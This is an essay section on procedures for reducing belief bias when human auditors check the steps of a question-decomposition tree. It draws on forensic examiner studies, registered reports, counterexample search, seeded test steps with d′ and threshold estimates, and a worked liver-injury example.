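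There is good evidence that extra information sways forensic examiners. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 disciplines. There is much less evidence that sequencing improves examiners' accuracy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one empirical study of second opinions in firearm examination. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. If examiners who knew it disagreed in 2 percent of cases, those who did not would disagree in about 9 percent.

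The study used practising examiners and real cases, which makes it unusually relevant to audits. But nobody knew the true answers, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the second examiner. Knowing the first conclusion had a larger effect when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which is a reason to hide who or what wrote the node. A supervisor should also hide any confidence score attached to the node. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people judged a face to be a closer match when told that the software had rated it as one, although the ratings were random.

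Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate, which resembles the Bayesian case for using plausibility. In response, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites Bill Thompson's model of how an examiner's threshold affects convictions. Irrelevant information that lowers the threshold can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. It can also lead to the same evidence being presented to the court twice, for example when an examiner treats a suspect's confession as a reason to see a match.

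Deriving an answer takes about as much work as answering the node again. It also has two problems that rarely arise in a fingerprint laboratory. First, someone asked whether the Nile or the Thames is longer will write "the Nile" without reading the child answers, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The supervisor therefore also has to hide the names in questions with familiar answers. Second, two people answering an open-ended question can draw different conclusions that both follow, so a mismatch is only a reason to look again.

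### Settling the standard before the results arrive

Results-blind review hides a study's findings from the people who judge its methods. Registered reports, its main form, do this by splitting peer review into two stages (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). Reviewers first judge the question, methods and analysis plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. In the second stage, reviewers check only that the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly (Center for Open Science, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, 2021).

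Published results support the hypothesis much less often in registered reports than in ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* cites two further comparisons with smaller gaps, 64 against 79 percent and 48 against 66, but both also counted studies preregistered without this kind of review.

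These percentages reflect what authors choose to submit and what journals publish, so they don't show that reviewers judged any inference better. Authors may prefer the format for riskier hypotheses. In the study that the Center for Open Science describes, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 matched papers. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, but the studies were not randomly assigned to a format. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of research on the format in psychology, called the evidence limited.

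*Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier trial, in which reviewers for a special issue of a political science journal saw manuscripts with the results removed. The issue drew 19 submissions and accepted three. Reviewers concentrated on theory and research design, and the editors thought the reviews were strong, but they had no ordinary reviews of the same papers to compare them with. Reviewers and authors found it hard to agree on what a null result would mean, and almost all submissions were experiments or statistical comparisons across cases.

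Hiding results can reduce the influence of belief. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, 413 journalists, journalism teachers and students rated how interested they were in reporting on real psychology studies. Those who saw the results preferred studies that agreed with their beliefs by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, while those who did not see them preferred studies that disagreed by 0.11 points. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant, and neither preference was significant by itself.

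A step auditor eventually has to see the conclusion in order to judge it, but can still work in the same two stages. In the first, the auditor sees the node's question and the children's questions but no answers, and writes down which child answers would support which conclusion. In the second, the auditor applies that rule to the real child answers. If someone tries to find out which river is longer by asking how many countries each one crosses, the auditor can object in the first stage, because no answer to that question would show which river is longer. Writing the rule first prevents auditors from inventing a missing premise after they have seen a conclusion they like.

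This procedure requires a second round for every step. Auditors will also fail to foresee some good evidence, and they may struggle with a child answer such as "no record found", as the political scientists did with null results.

### Looking for a case that breaks the step

The procedure can require the auditor to describe a situation in which every child answer is right and the node's answer is wrong, or to report that a search of a fixed length found none. This is meant to counter early stopping and misinterpreted necessity, in which people settle for child answers that are merely compatible with the conclusion. Scurich and Albright report a similar mistake among firearm examiners. A committee investigating false matches on a 2023 test found that some examiners had treated a lack of disagreement between bullets as enough agreement.

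Someone else can easily check a written counterexample. They can confirm in a minute that the Rhine crosses several countries and is shorter than the Volga, without any opinion about the Nile. Requiring a counterexample also protects valid steps with surprising answers. An auditor who doubts an answer of 3,000 litres of paint would have to describe a surface of 30,000 square metres that needs a different amount at 10 square metres a litre, which is impossible.

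It protects less well against plausible answers that don't follow, because a report of finding nothing is only as reliable as the search behind it. Someone who already believes the answer may search half-heartedly. Telling auditors that every step contains a fault would push them toward reporting faults that aren't there. On the 2023 test, some firearm examiners assumed that at least one bullet had to match, and they reported matches.

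Most of the support for this procedure is indirect. It comes from the study of Venn-diagram training, which did not measure belief bias, and from Weber's study of mathematicians, who tried numbers without being told to. In the closest test of considering the other side, showing people a model's arguments for both answers did not make them more accurate overall.

When child answers support a conclusion without proving it, a counterexample nearly always exists. The auditor then has to estimate how common such cases are, and belief can again influence that estimate.

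### Recording two ratings

Auditors first rate how well the child answers support the node's answer, and then rate how likely that answer is to be true. Without the second rating, they could record that an answer looks absurd only in their verdict on whether it follows.

If a step has strong support but low plausibility, as in the paint example, the supervisor can look for the problem in the child answers. A step with weak support but high plausibility deserves a second reader, because auditors are most inclined to pass steps of this kind. The supervisor also needs the plausibility ratings to sort steps into believable and unbelievable groups before correcting the auditor's threshold or estimating error rates separately for each group.

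Mahoney's reviewers showed that asking for separate ratings doesn't guarantee separate judgments. The study of registered reports dealt with this by having researchers rate eight qualities of each paper after reading the introduction and methods but before seeing the results. A step auditor has to see the answer to rate how well the child answers support it, so the cleaner arrangement is to have another person rate the answer's plausibility without seeing the child answers. That takes a few seconds per step. For the same reason, Evans and his colleagues used different people to rate believability and to judge validity, so their experiments didn't test whether a person who gives both ratings judges validity any better.

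### Testing auditors with steps whose verdict is known

To measure how much bias is left after these changes, the supervisor has to mix steps with known verdicts into the auditor's ordinary work. The set should include plausible and implausible answers, each in both valid and invalid steps. The best way to match the valid and invalid steps is the 1983 method of using the same conclusion in both. For instance, the supervisor can turn a sound step into an invalid one by keeping its answer and replacing the child answer it depends on with a true but irrelevant one.

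Suppose an auditor judges 160 such steps, 40 of each type:

| | Plausible answer | Implausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps accepted | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Invalid steps accepted | 16 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Threshold | −0.51 | +0.26 |

This auditor tells valid from invalid equally well in both columns but is much more lenient towards plausible answers. The gap between the thresholds is 0.77, with a standard error of about 0.23, so the supervisor can be fairly sure the gap is real and can demand more confidence before accepting a plausible answer. The difference in d′ is less certain. Its standard error is 0.46, and reducing that to 0.2 would take about 860 test steps. A supervisor can therefore detect a shifted threshold with fairly few test steps, but could miss a modest loss of ability on plausible steps for a long time.

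*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that several national bodies in the United States recommend testing forensic analysts without their knowledge, and ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing* sets out a model programme for submitting disguised samples to laboratories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Forensic Sciences Publishes Scientific Article on Mitigating Bias* reports that Costa Rica's document examiners have introduced such tests alongside sequential unmasking. Many laboratories don't use blind tests, and the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Report of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the likely reasons as cost, staffing, practical difficulties and doubts about the benefit.

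Easy tests do not serve this purpose. Scurich and Albright report that commercial firearm tests usually produced error rates of 1 percent or less, and that the testing company's president had acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. On the harder 2023 test, examiners wrongly declared a match in 19 percent of the comparisons that were not obvious eliminations. About half of the answers to those comparisons were "inconclusive", and the company scored them as correct because so many examiners had given them. An auditor allowed to answer "unclear" could avoid difficult steps in the same way. Scurich and Albright recommend collecting a confidence rating for every judgment and using the ratings to calculate how well each examiner distinguishes matches from non-matches.

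### Choosing between two steps

A supervisor can measure an auditor's ability separately from their threshold for accepting a step by showing two steps and asking which one follows. The two conclusions must be equally plausible, which is simplest to ensure by making them identical. For example, both conclusions could be that the Nile is longer, with one drawn from the rivers' lengths and the other from the number of countries they cross. An auditor with a d′ of 1 should choose correctly about 76 percent of the time.

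Auditors should see both steps in full, since belief affected students' choices in the forced-choice experiments that displayed only one set of premises. The method is good for measuring auditors, but it can't be used to judge a new step, because the supervisor doesn't know whether either option is valid. It might still serve as a warning. If auditors can't tell a new step from a copy in which an irrelevant statement replaces an important child answer, that answer probably isn't what persuades them.

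### A medical step

A node's question might be what caused a patient's liver injury. Its child answers are that her liver tests became abnormal three weeks after she started an antibiotic, that they returned to normal after she stopped it, and that this antibiotic is known to injure the liver in rare cases. The node's answer is that the antibiotic caused the injury. This answer is plausible and may well be true, but none of the child answers rules out another cause.

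| Procedure | What it changes at this node |
|---|---|
| Letters for all terms | The auditor sees unrelated statements and fails the step, as with nearly any other medical step |
| Hiding only the drug's name | The auditor can't add outside knowledge of its reputation but can still ask about other causes |
| Logic solver | The step fails until someone adds the premise that nothing else could have caused the injury |
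| Deriving the answer first | The auditor may write "probably the antibiotic, if tests excluded hepatitis", which is weaker than the proposed answer |
| Settling the standard first | The auditor lists timing, recovery and other causes as necessary, then finds no child answer about other causes |
| Counterexample search | The auditor describes a patient who caught hepatitis A at about the same time |
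| Two ratings | The auditor can record that the answer is likely but only moderately supported |
| Seeded steps | The supervisor learns how often this auditor passes similar steps with a missing cause |
| Choice between two steps | The auditor compares this step with one that adds negative tests for other causes |

The support is weaker than it looks because hepatitis A could also explain the patient's results. It usually clears up without treatment, so her liver tests would have risen and then recovered whether or not she stopped the antibiotic. The first two child answers fit both explanations, and the third only shows that the antibiotic is a possible cause. Reading the child answers more carefully doesn't reveal this, because the tree has no question about whether tests excluded viral hepatitis and other common causes. The solver, the standard settled beforehand and the counterexample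 search all lead to that question, and the supervisor can add it to the tree.

Suppose the answer is that they did. The step is now reasonably strong but not deductive, and a solver would still reject it unless someone added the premise that the injury must have had one of the causes considered. A doctor would accept that premise in many cases and doubt it in some. Whether it is good enough here is a medical judgment, which the auditor can't make with the medical content hidden.
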